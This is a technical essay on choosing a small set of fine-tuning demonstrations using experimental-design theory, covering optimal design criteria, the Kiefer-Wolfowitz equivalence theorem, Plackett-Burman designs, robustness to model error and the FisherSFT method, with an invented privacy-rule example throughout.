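# Choosing a Small Set of Behavioural Demonstrations by the Principles of Experimental Design

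## What is being designed when demonstrations are chosen?

Supervised fine-tuning trains a language model on pairs of inputs and desired outputs. It follows pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. The usual measure of error in fine-tuning is cross-entropy, which gives a larger penalty when the model assigns less probability to each successive piece of the desired output, as Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training*. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce this penalty. A demonstration is a pair made up of a prompt and a response that shows behaviour the developers want, such as declining a request or warning of a danger.

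Developers use demonstrations to teach values as well as skills. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) call fine-tuning on demonstrations the standard approach for companies that want a model to follow a written specification of its behaviour. Anthropic trains its Claude models on demonstrated responses to difficult questions, documents consistent with its own specification, and a range of reinforcement-learning tasks.

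Choosing which situations the demonstrations will show is a problem of experimental design, which is the planning of measurements before anyone takes them. The textbook example is weighing eight objects on a two-pan balance. Eight weighings in planned combinations estimate each weight with an eighth of the variance that eight separate weighings would give. *An Experimental Design Framework for Label-Efficient Supervised Finetuning of Large Language Models* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to language models. The "measurement" is a response that someone writes, and the design is the list of prompts that receive one.

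### A rule about private information

In an invented example, an assistant must not pass on a person's private information without that person's consent, unless someone's safety is at stake. Every request asks for private information about a third person, and requests differ in ten yes/no features. The correct response depends only on whether the person has consented and whether someone's safety is at stake. The other eight features are whether the message is polite, long, written at night, and written in English; whether the asker gives a name, claims to be in a hurry, and is a relative of the person; and whether the request is for a phone number rather than an address. The ten features give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations.

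| Consent given | Safety at stake | Intended response | Combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Decline | 256 |
| No | Yes | Share | 256 |
| Yes | No | Share | 256 |
| Yes | Yes | Share | 256 |

The rule depends on the two features jointly. Let c = 1 if there is consent and s = 1 if safety is at stake, with each 0 otherwise. The assistant should share exactly when c + s − cs = 1. The formula includes the product cs because safety changes the right answer only when consent is missing. Demonstrations of only the first and third rows are correct, but they also fit the simpler rule "share if and only if there is consent", which gives the wrong answer in an emergency without consent.

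The pool is the full set of candidates, and N is its size. Here it holds one prompt for each combination, so N = 1,024. The budget, k, is the number of demonstrations the developers can choose. Published experiments often use large budgets. Bhatt and colleagues, for example, chose 20,000 to 45,000 prompts from a pool of 99,000. In the privacy example, k might be eight or twenty.

The feature map turns each example into a vector, so that a computer can calculate distances and similarities. In the ten-answer example, the vector is the list of answers. Real prompts do not come with such a list, so researchers commonly take the vector from inside the model. Bhatt and colleagues use the last hidden state, the internal activity from which the model computes its next word.

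The choice of feature map determines much of what gets selected, so a description of a selection method is incomplete without it. Suppose two requests both lack consent and differ only in that safety is at stake in one of them. On the ten-feature map they are nearest neighbours, one step apart, but they call for opposite responses. A selection method that treats close prompts as interchangeable is unlikely to include both. *Disentangling the Roles of Representation and Selection in Data Pruning* (Du, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the map matters by selecting 30% of a hate-speech dataset in several ways. Two different selection objectives applied to the same vectors (gradients, which record how each example would change the model's parameters) picked sets that shared 79% of their members. The same objective applied to two kinds of vector, gradients and hidden states, picked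 sets that shared only 26%, slightly less than the 30% expected of two random sets. The models were small and the task was classification, so the figures may not carry over to a large assistant.

### The formal problem

Let x₁, …, x_N be the prompts in the pool and S the set of k chosen ones. Fine-tuning on S and its responses, by some fixed procedure, produces a model with parameters θ(S). Let T be the distribution of situations that the model will meet in use, and let ℓ(θ, x) measure how far the model's behaviour in situation x departs from the intended behaviour. The problem is to find the set S, with |S| = k, that minimises

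R(S) = E_{x∼T} [ ℓ(θ(S), x) ],

the expected departure over situations that are mostly not in S.

Nobody can minimise R(S) by trying every candidate set, because there are about 5 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose twenty prompts from 1,024, and each would need its own responses and its own training run. Qin, Qin and colleagues (2026) state a closely related objective in *Hidden Cartographer* and call direct optimisation impractical for this reason. Theories of selection therefore replace R(S) with a quantity that can be computed before the final training run, and they differ in which quantity they use.

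Another difficulty is that the distribution T may not resemble the pool. When it does, a set that represents the pool well probably represents T too. Most selection studies are close to this situation, or at least score their models on standard examinations. But a developer who is teaching values cares about situations unlike anything in the pool, and the demonstrations may not settle what the intended behaviour is there. Li and colleagues built a case where this happened. They trained two copies of one pretrained model on documents that explained a set of cheese preferences, using affordability as the explanation for one copy and a liking for American things for the other. They then gave both copies identical demonstrations of the cheese preferences. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper items in unrelated fields such as art and transport, and the second endorsed more pro-American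 positions on political questions. The result shows that θ(S) depends on what the model learned before it saw S, and that one set of demonstrations can fit two values. It doesn't show how often ordinary training goes wrong in this way, because the experimenters created the difference deliberately.

### Choosing prompts and pruning demonstrations

Two tasks share the formula above and are often confused. In the first, the pool contains only prompts. Someone picks k of them and experts write the responses, so the scarce resource is expert labour. Arabelly, Nemade and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Task Diversity in Label Efficient Supervised Finetuning of LLMs*, call this label-efficient learning and distinguish it from data selection, where the responses already exist. Bhatt and colleagues also work on the first task, but they choose the whole set in one step, without active learning's repeated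 rounds of choosing and retraining.

The second task, data pruning, starts from finished demonstrations and discards most of them, usually to save computation. *FisherSFT* (Deb, Thekumparampil and colleagues, 2025), for instance, selects n sentences from N existing ones because the computation needed for fine-tuning grows in proportion to n. But the selection itself can take enough computation to cancel the saving. *Rethinking Data Selection* (Pandia, Misra and Ettinger, 2026) compares five scores of an example's difficulty and points out that all but one of them require training on the full dataset first, and that one requires doing so twice.

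Pruning existing demonstrations and choosing prompts differ in the information available. Someone pruning can check how good a response is, how probable it is under the model, or which direction training on it would move the parameters. Someone choosing prompts can check none of these, because the responses have not been written. They can compute the hidden state that a prompt produces, but not the gradient of the training loss, which depends on the desired response. Du and colleagues found gradients more useful than hidden states for selection, so prompts have to be chosen using the less useful vectors.

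An obvious workaround is to let the model write provisional responses and then apply a pruning method to those. Qin and colleagues tried this on medical questions with four published methods, each selecting 15% of the pool, and compared the results with selection based on the true responses. Two methods lost about a point and a half of average accuracy. LESS, which compares gradients, fell from 49.4% to 39.7%, and LEAD, which tracks the model's uncertainty, fell from 50.3% to 34.0%. A random 15% scored 48.6% in the same study's main comparison. LESS and LEAD were therefore slightly better than random selection at pruning but far worse at choosing prompts, so a good result on one task is weak evidence about the other.

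The two can also happen in sequence. Qin and colleagues' own method has an annotation budget and a smaller training budget. In the medical experiments, experts supply answers for 30% of the pool, and half of those examples are used for training.

The privacy example belongs to the first task. A short program could produce all 1,024 requests in a moment. The responses take more work, because a person with judgement has to write or at least approve each one. A response may need to decline without insulting the asker, or to give an ambulance crew the address and nothing else.

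### Three answers

Optimal design, the oldest body of theory, is used to choose the examples that give the most precise estimates of a model's parameters. It assumes a model of known form, usually a linear one, in which the response depends on a weighted sum of features. Under that assumption, a designer can rank sets of examples by how precisely they would determine the weights, before anyone has written a response. Deb and colleagues apply the theory to fine-tuning by treating the last layer of the language model as a statistical regression on the model's internal vectors. They repeatedly add the sentence that contributes the most information, then train the whole network on the resulting set. The method's main weakness is that the assumed form may be wrong. If the designer of the privacy set lists ten features but omits the product of consent and safety, the design may be excellent for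 estimating ten separate effects but contain nothing meant to measure the joint effect that the rule depends on.

Coverage criteria require every region of the prompt space to be represented, with regions defined by the feature map, and they need no model of the response. One version limits the distance from any prompt in the pool to the nearest chosen one; another maximises the total similarity between the pool's prompts and their nearest chosen examples. These criteria suit teaching behaviour because a developer often cannot write down the form of the rule but can say that emergencies should appear somewhere. Their usefulness depends on the feature map, since a set can come close to every prompt on eight irrelevant features and still cover the two relevant ones poorly.

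Coresets come from the study of large computations. A coreset is a small subset, with a weight on each member, whose total loss stays close to the loss of the whole pool for every setting of the model under consideration. Training on the subset then stands in for training on everything. The idea fits pruning most naturally, since the loss of a demonstration involves its response. Schmidt and colleagues describe a relative of it, a method that picks small weighted subsets of a training batch so that their combined gradient approximates that of a much larger batch. A coreset also inherits the pool's proportions. If safety is at stake in one request in a hundred, mistakes on those requests account for roughly a hundredth of the loss that the coreset has to match, however grave they are. (The word has a second use. In the comparisons by Qin and colleagues, "Coreset" labels a method that covers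 the pool with balls of equal radius, which is a coverage criterion.)

### Why random choice is the comparison

A model that does well after training on a chosen tenth of the pool might have done as well with any other tenth. To check this, researchers can train on a random baseline, a subset of the same size drawn uniformly from the same pool. *OnceSelect* (2026), a paper on models that handle images and text, notes that this baseline shows whether a method brings any benefit beyond using fewer examples. Drawing a random subset takes almost no computation, while Bhatt and colleagues needed twelve hours just to compute the vectors for their pool. A single draw is not enough, because luck affects both the draw and the training. Bhatt and colleagues averaged the random baseline over six runs and the other methods over three.

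Random choice is hard to beat. In Qin and colleagues' financial tests, it scored higher on average than all twelve rival methods, and only the method the paper proposes did better. Pandia and colleagues offer an explanation. They grouped the examples of three question-answering datasets into clusters and compared each cluster's share of the full data with its share of the selected subset. Random subsets matched the full data most closely in every setting, and across methods and budgets a poorer match went with lower accuracy (rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90). They leave open whether the poorer match caused the lower accuracy. On a mixed pool spanning many subjects, where a random draw is less likely to be balanced, their coverage method beat random choice by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points at every budget on a broad knowledge test, but it trailed random choice at the two smallest budgets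 on a programming test.

The explanation also suggests that random choice should fail at very small budgets and on cases that are rare in the pool. In the privacy example, a random set of eight requests misses at least one of the four combinations of consent and safety about 37% of the time. With twenty requests the figure is about 1%, so a clever design can do little to improve coverage of the combinations. But if the pool came from real traffic and safety were at stake in one request in a hundred, about 82% of random sets of twenty would contain no such request and so would not demonstrate the exception to the rule.

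A designer who knows that safety matters can fix this without any theory by dividing the budget among the four combinations and drawing at random within each. The simpler of Arabelly and colleagues' two methods similarly gives each labelled task a roughly equal share. This is a harder baseline for a sophisticated criterion to beat than plain random choice, since a win over plain random choice may reflect only the balance that a few labels would have supplied.

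## Which examples carry the most information in optimal design theory?

An equal split of the budget among the four combinations of consent and safety sounds sensible. Optimal design theory offers a way to check whether it is the best split, for a stated model and a stated aim. The theory starts from linear regression, in which each response is a number:

y = f(x)ᵀθ + ε.

Here f(x) is the example's feature vector, with p entries, and θ is a list of p unknown weights. ε is a random error with mean zero and variance σ², independent across responses. In the privacy example, y could be +1 for sharing and −1 for declining, and the errors would come from slips and disagreements among the people who write the responses.

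### From feature vectors to variances

Let F be the table whose k rows are the feature vectors of the chosen examples. Least squares, the usual fitting method, picks the weights with the smallest total squared error, which are θ̂ = (FᵀF)⁻¹Fᵀy. Substituting Fθ + ε for y shows that the estimate misses the true weights by (FᵀF)⁻¹Fᵀε, and the covariance matrix of that miss is σ²(FᵀF)⁻¹. The matrix inside the inverse is the information matrix:

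M = FᵀF = f(x₁)f(x₁)ᵀ + … + f(x_k)f(x_k)ᵀ.

Each chosen example adds a p-by-p matrix of the pairwise products of its features to the information matrix M. The diagonal of σ²M⁻¹ gives the variance of each estimated weight. The predicted response at any x, chosen or not, has variance σ²f(x)ᵀM⁻¹f(x). These variances don't depend on the responses y, so a designer can compare sets of prompts without them.

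How much information an example carries depends on which other examples are chosen. Suppose every chosen request from a relative is polite and every other chosen request is rude. The two features are then perfectly correlated, so the information matrix M has no inverse and the features' effects can't be separated. Adding more polite requests from relatives won't change this, but adding one rude request from a relative will make the effects separable.

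Theorists usually describe a design ξ by the share wᵢ of the budget that goes to each example xᵢ. The information matrix per observation is M(ξ) = Σ wᵢ f(xᵢ)f(xᵢ)ᵀ, and the covariance of the estimates is (σ²/k)M(ξ)⁻¹. Doubling the budget k therefore halves every variance, whatever the design.

One design can be better than another for some weights and worse for others, so choosing between them requires scoring each with a single number. The usual criteria for doing this are named by letters.

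| Criterion | Quantity to minimise | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| D | Determinant of M⁻¹ | A large joint region of uncertainty for all the weights |
| A | Trace of M⁻¹ (the sum of its diagonal) | High average variance of the weights |
| E | Largest eigenvalue of M⁻¹ | One combination of weights that the data barely determine |
| G | Largest value of f(x)ᵀM⁻¹f(x) over all x | One badly predicted case |
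| I | Average value of f(x)ᵀM⁻¹f(x) over all x | Poor predictions on average |

Most authors state D-optimality as maximising the determinant of M, which is equivalent to minimising the determinant of M⁻¹. *Optimal Experimental Design for the Polynomial Maximization Method* (2026) also lists c-optimality, which targets one chosen combination of weights. This criterion would suit a designer who cared only about how consent and safety act together.

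D-optimality has a practical advantage when the choice of features is arbitrary, because rescaling or mixing them by any invertible linear map multiplies every design's determinant by the same constant, so their ranking stays the same. Rankings by A- and E-optimality can change when a message's length is measured in words instead of characters.

### The equivalence theorem

Kirstine Smith, a Danish statistician working with Karl Pearson in London, posed the G problem a century ago. In *On the Standard Deviations of Adjusted and Interpolated Values* (1918), she asked where an experimenter fitting a polynomial should take observations to make the maximum prediction variance within the working range as low as possible. For a polynomial of degree m, which has m + 1 coefficients, she proved that this maximum cannot fall below (m + 1)σ²/k. Dividing the k observations into m + 1 equal groups achieves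 this value at each group, because the prediction there is the group's mean. For each degree up to six, she found the only placement of the groups that keeps the variance at points between them from exceeding this minimum. Atkinson, in *Randomisation, Replication, Response Surfaces and Rosemary*, calls the paper "35 years ahead of its time".

Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1960), in *The Equivalence of Two Extremum Problems*, showed that Smith's aim and D-optimality lead to the same place. Write d(x, ξ) = f(x)ᵀM(ξ)⁻¹f(x) for the prediction variance in units of σ²/k. Their theorem covers any linear model with p weights, and it makes three statements equivalent:

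- the design ξ maximises the determinant of M(ξ);
- the design ξ minimises the largest value of d(x, ξ);
- the largest value of d(x, ξ) is exactly p.

*Kiefer-Wolfowitz Equivalence Theorem, Duality* (Sagnol, 2014) gives a proof that fits on a page. The average of d(x, ξ) over the design's own points is the trace of M⁻¹M, which is p, so its maximum is at least p. Moving a small share of the budget from the whole design to a single point x changes the logarithm of the determinant at the rate d(x, ξ) − p. If the design is D-optimal, no such move can increase the determinant, so d(x, ξ) is at most p everywhere. Conversely, if d(x, ξ) is at most p everywhere, no small move can improve the design, and because log det is concave, the design is D-optimal.

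The third statement lets us test a proposed design by computing d at every candidate and checking whether any value exceeds p. A value above p also shows where to add observations. Kiefer's *General Equivalence Theory for Optimum Designs (Approximate Theory)* extends such tests to other criteria, including E.

### A quadratic on the interval from −1 to 1

Take f(x) = (1, x, x²), so that p = 3, and put a third of the observations at each of −1, 0 and 1. The average of x² over the design is 2/3, and so is the average of x⁴. The odd powers average zero. Therefore

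M = [1, 0, 2/3; 0, 2/3, 0; 2/3, 0, 2/3] and M⁻¹ = [3, 0, −3; 0, 3/2, 0; −3, 0, 9/2],

with semicolons separating the rows. Multiplying out f(x)ᵀM⁻¹f(x) gives

d(x) = 3 − 4.5x² + 4.5x⁴ = 3 − 4.5x²(1 − x²).

The subtracted part is never negative on the interval, so d(x) is at most 3, and it equals 3 at the three design points. The design is therefore both D-optimal and G-optimal by the theorem.

Uniform random sampling does much worse at the edges. With many observations spread evenly over the interval, x² averages 1/3 and x⁴ averages 1/5, and the same calculation gives d(x) = 2.25 − 4.5x² + 11.25x⁴. This reaches 9 at both ends, so random sampling needs three times as many observations for the same worst-case variance. (Small random samples do worse still on average, because of their accidental imbalance.)

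The factor of three applies to the G criterion. Random sampling needs about 1.7 times as many observations as the three-point design to match it on the determinant, and 1.25 times as many to match it on average prediction variance. The best design also changes with the criterion. Under A and I, the best shares of observations at −1, 0 and 1 are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and under E they are 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5. Compared with the equal split, the I-optimal design lowers the average prediction variance from 2.4 to 2.13 but raises the maximum from 3 to 4, so the equal split is better for a designer who fears a single bad prediction.

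Optimal designs sometimes beat sensible ones by only a little. For a full quadratic in two variables, Atkinson reports that the ordinary three-by-three grid has a D-efficiency of 97.4%, so an optimal design would need 97.4% as many observations for equal precision. The gains are large when the alternative design places few observations at the informative extremes.

### Why a larger pool does not need a larger set

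The quadratic design used only three points from an interval that contains infinitely many. A design needs at least p distinct points, because with fewer M has no inverse. The number needed also has an upper limit. M is a weighted average of the tables f(x)f(x)ᵀ, which are symmetric and p-by-p, so each has p(p + 1)/2 separate entries. Any weighted average of points in a d-dimensional space can be written as a weighted average of at most d + 1 of them. Kiefer and Wolfowitz use this fact to show that p(p + 1)/2 + 1 points, suitably weighted, can reproduce the information matrix of any design. With eleven weights (p = 11) the limit is 67, however many prompts the pool holds.

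Particular models often need far fewer points. De la Garza (1954) proved in *Spacing of Information in Polynomial Regression* that m + 1 points always suffice for a polynomial of degree m. For a cubic, the D-optimal points are ±1 and ±1/√5 with equal weights, according to Imperial College London's *Optimal Designs for Polynomial Regression in One Variable*.

Harman and Rosa (2025), in *Removal of Redundant Candidate Points for the Exact D-Optimal Design Problem*, tested this at scale on pools of 10,000 to 100 million random vectors, for models with three to seven parameters. The best design by proportions used fewer than 30 distinct points in every setting. After they removed every candidate that provably could not belong to an optimal set of the required size, about 100 or fewer remained, and that number depended only weakly on the size of the pool. This is because the D-optimal points lie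 on the surface of the smallest ellipsoid, centred at the origin, that encloses all the feature vectors, and most of a large pool lies inside it. Harman and Rosa acknowledge that random vectors make the method look somewhat more effective. In a food-mixture problem with 9,991 candidates, 390 remained.

With unrestricted two-level features, such as the ten yes/no answers in the privacy example, every candidate lies on that surface. If each answer is coded as +1 or −1, all 1,024 feature vectors have the same length, so no single request is more informative than another. How informative a set is depends entirely on how the chosen requests balance.

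### Whole numbers and greedy selection

A design that gives each point a proportion of the budget is called approximate, because the proportions may not yield whole numbers of observations, as with a third of twenty. An exact design assigns a whole number of observations to each point. The difference matters most when the budget is small. Atkinson notes that for a quadratic with four observations, the exact D-optimal design repeats one of the three points, while the exact G-optimal design uses four separate points. The two criteria are therefore not equivalent for exact designs. The repeated-point design is still 94.5% as efficient as the ideal proportions.

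Finding the best approximate design is a convex problem that software can solve for pools of several million, while finding the best exact design is a much harder integer problem. One shortcut is to round the proportions in the best approximate design. Pukelsheim and Rieder (1992), in *Efficient rounding of approximate designs*, identified the rounding rule that loses least under a wide family of criteria. It is the same rule John Quincy Adams proposed for apportioning seats in a legislature. The approximate optimum is also an upper bound for exact designs, so if an exact design reaches 95% of it, no other exact design of that size can be more than about 5% better.

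Greedy selection builds an exact set one example at a time. Using the information matrix as a sum, adding an example with vector f changes the log determinant by

log det(M + ffᵀ) − log det M = log(1 + fᵀM⁻¹f).

The best next example is therefore the one whose response the current set predicts least precisely. Since M has no inverse until there are p suitable examples, the procedure usually starts from a small multiple of the identity matrix. On the quadratic, greedy selection picks one end of the interval first because that vector is longest, then the opposite end, then zero, which completes the optimal three-point design. In harder problems it can miss the optimum, and exchange algorithms try to improve the result by swapping a chosen example for an unchosen one. The gain from adding an example never increases as the set grows. This property, called submodularity, limits how far greedy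 selection can fall short of the optimum.

### Twelve requests for ten features

Suppose the designer of the privacy set lists ten features, codes each as +1 or −1, and assumes that each contributes separately to the response. With a constant, the model has eleven weights. A design that R. L. Plackett and J. P. Burman published in 1946 suits this case. According to pyDOE's *Plackett-Burman Designs*, the number of runs in such designs is a multiple of four, and the 12-run version handles up to eleven factors. Eleven of its rows are shifted copies of one pattern of pluses and minuses, and the twelfth is all minuses.

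Each feature takes each value in six of the twelve requests, and each of the four combinations of any two features appears three times. The columns are uncorrelated, so M is twelve times the identity matrix and each weight has variance σ²/12. Changing one feature at a time from a fixed starting request would take eleven requests and leave each feature's weight with variance σ²/2. Under the separate-effects model, d(x) equals 11, the number of weights, at all 1,024 requests, so no set of twelve can do better than the Plackett-Burman design. *Optimal designs for two-level main effects models on a restricted design region* (2018) gives the general result that balanced and uncorrelated two-level designs are optimal when all combinations are allowed.

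But the privacy rule also contains a product. Let u be +1 with consent and −1 without, and let v be +1 when safety is at stake and −1 otherwise. The correct response is

y = ½ + ½u + ½v − ½uv.

The twelve requests include three for each combination of consent and safety, so the demonstrations show the exception, but it is hard to attribute to particular features. According to the manual of the statistics firm SigmaZone, each two-factor interaction in a Plackett-Burman design is partly aliased with (mixed into) the individual effect of every feature outside that interaction. In the 12-run design, the correlation between the interaction and each of these effects is 1/3 or −1/3, as JMP's *Example of a Plackett-Burman Design* shows.

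If all twelve responses are correct, the fitted weights on consent and safety are right, but each of the eight irrelevant features receives a third of the interaction's weight, which is 1/6 in size. When the fitted formula is used to decide all 1,024 requests, with information shared whenever its value is positive, it gets 111 wrong. It refuses 37 of the 256 emergencies without consent and 37 of the 256 ordinary requests with consent, and it shares information in 37 of the 256 cases with neither. These errors come entirely from the weight on irrelevant features such as politeness and time of day. Without that weight, the formula would be ½ + ½u + ½v, which is positive exactly when sharing is right, even though it has no product term.

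A designer who suspects the right pair of features can correct the fit even after the responses arrive. JMP demonstrates this by adding one suspected interaction to the fitted model, assuming that no other is active. In the privacy example this removes the bias, but the interaction's weight has variance 0.75σ², nine times that of a weight in the original fit. Planning for the interaction in advance gives a more precise estimate. A standard 16-run design has fifteen uncorrelated columns. Consent and safety take two, their product takes a third, and the other eight features fit in the remaining twelve. With four extra requests, the designer can therefore estimate all twelve weights with variance σ²/16 each.

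A designer who does not know which product matters needs more requests. Estimating weights for the products of all 45 pairs of features, along with the eleven original weights, would take at least 56. A smaller option is to add the mirror image of each of the twelve requests, with every answer reversed, for a total of 24. None of the 45 products then biases the estimates of the single-feature weights, although the products' effects remain mixed with one another. A designer who knows that only consent and safety matter can divide the requests equally among the four combinations of those two features, which is D-optimal for the four weights in the correct formula.

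### When the model is wrong

The twelve requests show that precision and correctness are separate. Box and Draper (1959), in *A Basis for the Selection of a Response Surface Design*, divided the error of a fitted formula into variance error, which comes from noise in the observations, and bias error, which comes from fitting a formula of the wrong form. They proposed designing experiments on the assumption that the model is always somewhat incorrect.

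Their simplest case is a straight line fitted to a response that is really quadratic. Wiens (2015), in *Robustness of Design*, works it through for a balanced design on the interval from −1 to 1. Let τ be the average of x² over the design points and φ the true coefficient of x². Averaged over the interval, the squared error of the predictions is

(σ²/k)(1 + 1/(3τ)) + φ²[(τ − 1/3)² + 4/45].

The first part is variance and the second is bias. Putting half the observations at each end makes τ = 1, which is best for variance. Spreading them evenly makes τ = 1/3, which is best for bias. The two-ended design has a third less variance than the spread design but six times as much squared bias. More observations shrink only the variance, so the spread design has less total error once k exceeds 1.5σ²/φ². If the curvature φ is half the size of the noise σ, that means more than six observations.

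Box and Draper measured the spread of a design by the root mean square distance of its points from the centre. The best spread is 0.58 when only bias matters, 0.62 when bias and variance contribute equally to the error, and 0.72 when variance contributes four times as much as bias. If only variance matters, the points should be as far out as possible. Box and Draper concluded that the best design in typical cases is nearly the one that ignores variance. They based this on a judgement that an experimenter will typically choose a formula whose bias and variance contribute about equally, and they admitted that this standard was not precise. But the result of 0.72 shows that the conclusion still holds when variance contributes considerably more than bias.

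Concentrating observations at two points also hides any curvature, because a straight line fits the averages at two points perfectly whatever the true curve is. Smith had already noticed the conflict between low worst-case variance and checking the form of the function. Her compromise was to spread observations evenly, with extra clusters at the ends.

Model-robust designs make such compromises systematic. Wiens (2025), in *Minimum Variance Designs With Constrained Maximum Bias*, considers every departure from the assumed model up to a given size and minimises a weighted sum of the variance and the worst possible squared bias. The result is the I-optimal design when all the weight is on variance and the uniform design when it is all on bias. He proves that the designs in between also solve a more practical problem, minimising variance under a given cap on bias. In his example of a line fitted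 over 40 equally spaced points, his formulas give the two-ended design a variance score of 54 and a worst-case squared bias of 20, compared with 80 and 1 for the uniform design.

Uniform allocation removes this bias because, over the whole space, the missing term is uncorrelated with the terms in the model. In the privacy example, the product uv is uncorrelated with each individual feature across all 1,024 requests. Doubt about the model is therefore a reason to spread examples out, which coverage criteria also aim to do. To get most of the benefit simply, Wiens suggests starting with the classical optimal design and, where it repeats a point several times, spreading the repeats over nearby points. *D-optimal design for polynomial regression* supports this approach, reporting that departures from the ideal design matter much less than departures from the model.

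### When the best design depends on the answer

In a linear model the information matrix does not depend on the unknown weights, but in most other models it does. For example, *Optimal experimental designs for inverse quadratic regression models* (2008) gives an optimal design with observations at √(θ₀/θ₂) and at fixed multiples of it, where θ₀ and θ₂ are among the parameters the experiment is meant to estimate.

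Yes-or-no responses raise the same problem. Suppose emergencies vary in severity, x, and a reviewer approves sharing an address with probability 1/(1 + e^−(x − μ)), where μ is the severity at which reviewers split evenly. The designer wants to estimate μ and how sharply opinion changes around it. A case with approval probability q contributes information in proportion to q(1 − q), so cases on which everyone agrees contribute almost nothing. *D-optimal Approximate Design for Binary Regression and Quantal Response in Toxicology Studies* (2022) gives the equivalence theorem for this setting, in which a weight of this kind multiplies the prediction variance. In the severity example, the D-optimal design puts half the cases where 18% of reviewers would approve and half where 82% would, but the designer must know μ to locate those cases.

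A locally optimal design treats a best guess for the unknown parameters as correct, so its efficiency can fall quickly when the guess is wrong. The table compares it with a design that puts a third of the cases at the guessed threshold, a third 2.5 units below it and a third 2.5 units above. If the guess is off by two units, a case expected to divide reviewers evenly would instead be approved by 12% or 88% of them, depending on the direction of the error.

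| Design | Guess correct | Guess wrong by 2 | Guess wrong by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locally optimal, two points | 100% | 56% | 12% |
| Spread, three points | 87% | 71% | 22% |

The spread design gives up 13% of its efficiency when the guess is right, but it is better when the guess is seriously wrong. Bayesian and minimax designs are two ways of deciding how much efficiency to give up. A Bayesian designer puts a probability distribution on the unknown parameters and maximises the average of log det M over it. A minimax designer sets a range of plausible values and chooses the design whose worst result within that range is best. The Bayesian method uses more of what the designer knows, but it can give poor results for parameter values the designer considers unlikely. The minimax method protects against poor results at those values too, but it may devote much of the experiment to them.

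A second form of Bayesian design measures information by the expected reduction in uncertainty about the parameters. For a linear model with normally distributed errors and a normal prior with covariance Σ₀, the expected reduction is ½ log det(I + Σ₀M/σ²). This again does not depend on the responses, and with a very broad prior it ranks designs with an invertible M almost exactly as D-optimality does. The prior also serves the same purpose as the small identity matrix that starts greedy selection, so the formula remains usable when there are fewer examples than weights. In that case, the designer learns nothing beyond the prior about directions that no example covers.

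## Does optimal design still work when the learner is a language model?

So far, each response has been a single number predicted by a weighted sum of known features. A language model responds with text, and fine-tuning can change billions of parameters. Deb and colleagues' method, FisherSFT, applies optimal design only to the network's last layer, which has the form of a regression.

### From next words to an information matrix

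A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, the network turns the preceding text into a vector x with p entries, called an embedding. The last layer holds a list of weights θ_ℓ for each of the L tokens in the vocabulary. It gives token ℓ the score θ_ℓᵀx and turns the scores into probabilities:

q_ℓ = exp(θ_ℓᵀx) / [exp(θ₁ᵀx) + … + exp(θ_Lᵀx)].

This is multinomial logistic regression, which extends yes-or-no regression to many possible answers. If the embeddings stay fixed, the information that a set of sentences carries about the weights is the Hessian of the training loss, a matrix of second derivatives. Apart from a constant factor, it is

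H = Σ (diag(q) − qqᵀ) ⊗ xxᵀ,

where the sum runs over every token position in the chosen sentences. The matrix diag(q) has the probabilities on its diagonal, and ⊗ multiplies each entry of the first matrix by the whole of the second. With p around 1,000 and L above 100,000, H has more than a hundred million rows. It also depends on the probabilities q, and so on the weights that training is meant to find.

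Deb and colleagues avoid both problems with a lower bound. If every eigenvalue of diag(q) − qqᵀ is at least some positive number γ, then the determinant of H is at least a constant times a power of the determinant of V = Σ xxᵀ. This smaller matrix has p rows and contains no probabilities. It is the information matrix for a linear regression on the embeddings, so maximising its determinant gives a D-optimal design.

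The condition on γ cannot hold as written. Adding the same amount to every token's score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so no data can determine that amount. Multiplying diag(q) − qqᵀ by a vector of ones gives q − q = 0, so one eigenvalue is always zero and so is the determinant of H. The argument works only for weights that sum to zero across the vocabulary, a restriction the preprint introduces later to prove its error bound. The preprint also raises the determinant of V to the length of the embedding, but the exponent should be the vocabulary size L, or L − 1 under the restriction. Neither correction changes the selected sentences, because the same set maximises every positive power of a determinant.

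The bound does lose the weighting by uncertainty, which matters. With two possible tokens, the nonzero eigenvalue is 2q(1 − q). It equals 0.5 when the tokens are equally likely and about 0.02 when one has a probability of 99%. The uncertain position therefore carries about 25 times as much information about the weights, but V counts the two positions equally. In a reply to a privacy request, a few tokens may determine whether the assistant shares or declines, and V gives them no more weight than the tokens that only affect wording.

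### Choosing sentences greedily

FisherSFT selects sentences greedily, starting with V as the identity matrix. A sentence's gain is the increase in log det V from adding all its token embeddings to the sum at once.

Recalculating every gain at every step would be slow. Because log det is submodular, an old gain is an upper bound on the current one. FisherSFT therefore stores the old gains and recalculates one only if it exceeds the best gain found so far in that step. It also processes sentences in parallel batches. It chooses the same set as the slow version would.

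An invented example with four one-token sentences shows both the method and the shortcut.

| Sentence | Embedding | Gain at first step | Gain after A is chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 1.61 | – |
| B | (1.8, 0) | 1.44 | 0.50 |
| C | (0, 1) | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| D | (0, 0.7) | 0.40 | Not calculated |

The algorithm picks C second because A already covers B's direction, even though B initially looked almost as informative as A. It skips D because D's old gain of 0.40 is already below C's 0.69.

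The budget counts sentences, but V sums over tokens, so a long sentence tends to have a larger gain than a short one. A FisherSFT set may therefore contain more text than a random set with the same number of sentences.

### What the error bound requires

Deb and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the largest total error in the token scores of any sentence in the pool is at most roughly proportional to pL/√k. Halving the guaranteed error takes four times the budget. The proof assumes that the softmax model above is true and that the embeddings stay fixed. It also assumes that choosing an already selected sentence again would never add much more information than choosing the best sentence still available, so the pool must not run out of informative sentences.

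The numbers in the theorem are far from those of a working language model. It limits every score to between −1 and 1, so with 100,000 tokens, no token could have a probability above 0.0074%, although language models often predict the next word with near certainty. Allowing a probability of one half would replace a constant factor of about 7 in the bound with one of about 100,000. The original limits already prevent large errors in the scores. For p = 1,000 and L = 100,000, the theorem improves on this trivial bound only beyond about 25 billion sentences, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The theorem shows how error shrinks with the budget in an idealised regression, but it can't be used to certify a set of a few hundred demonstrations.

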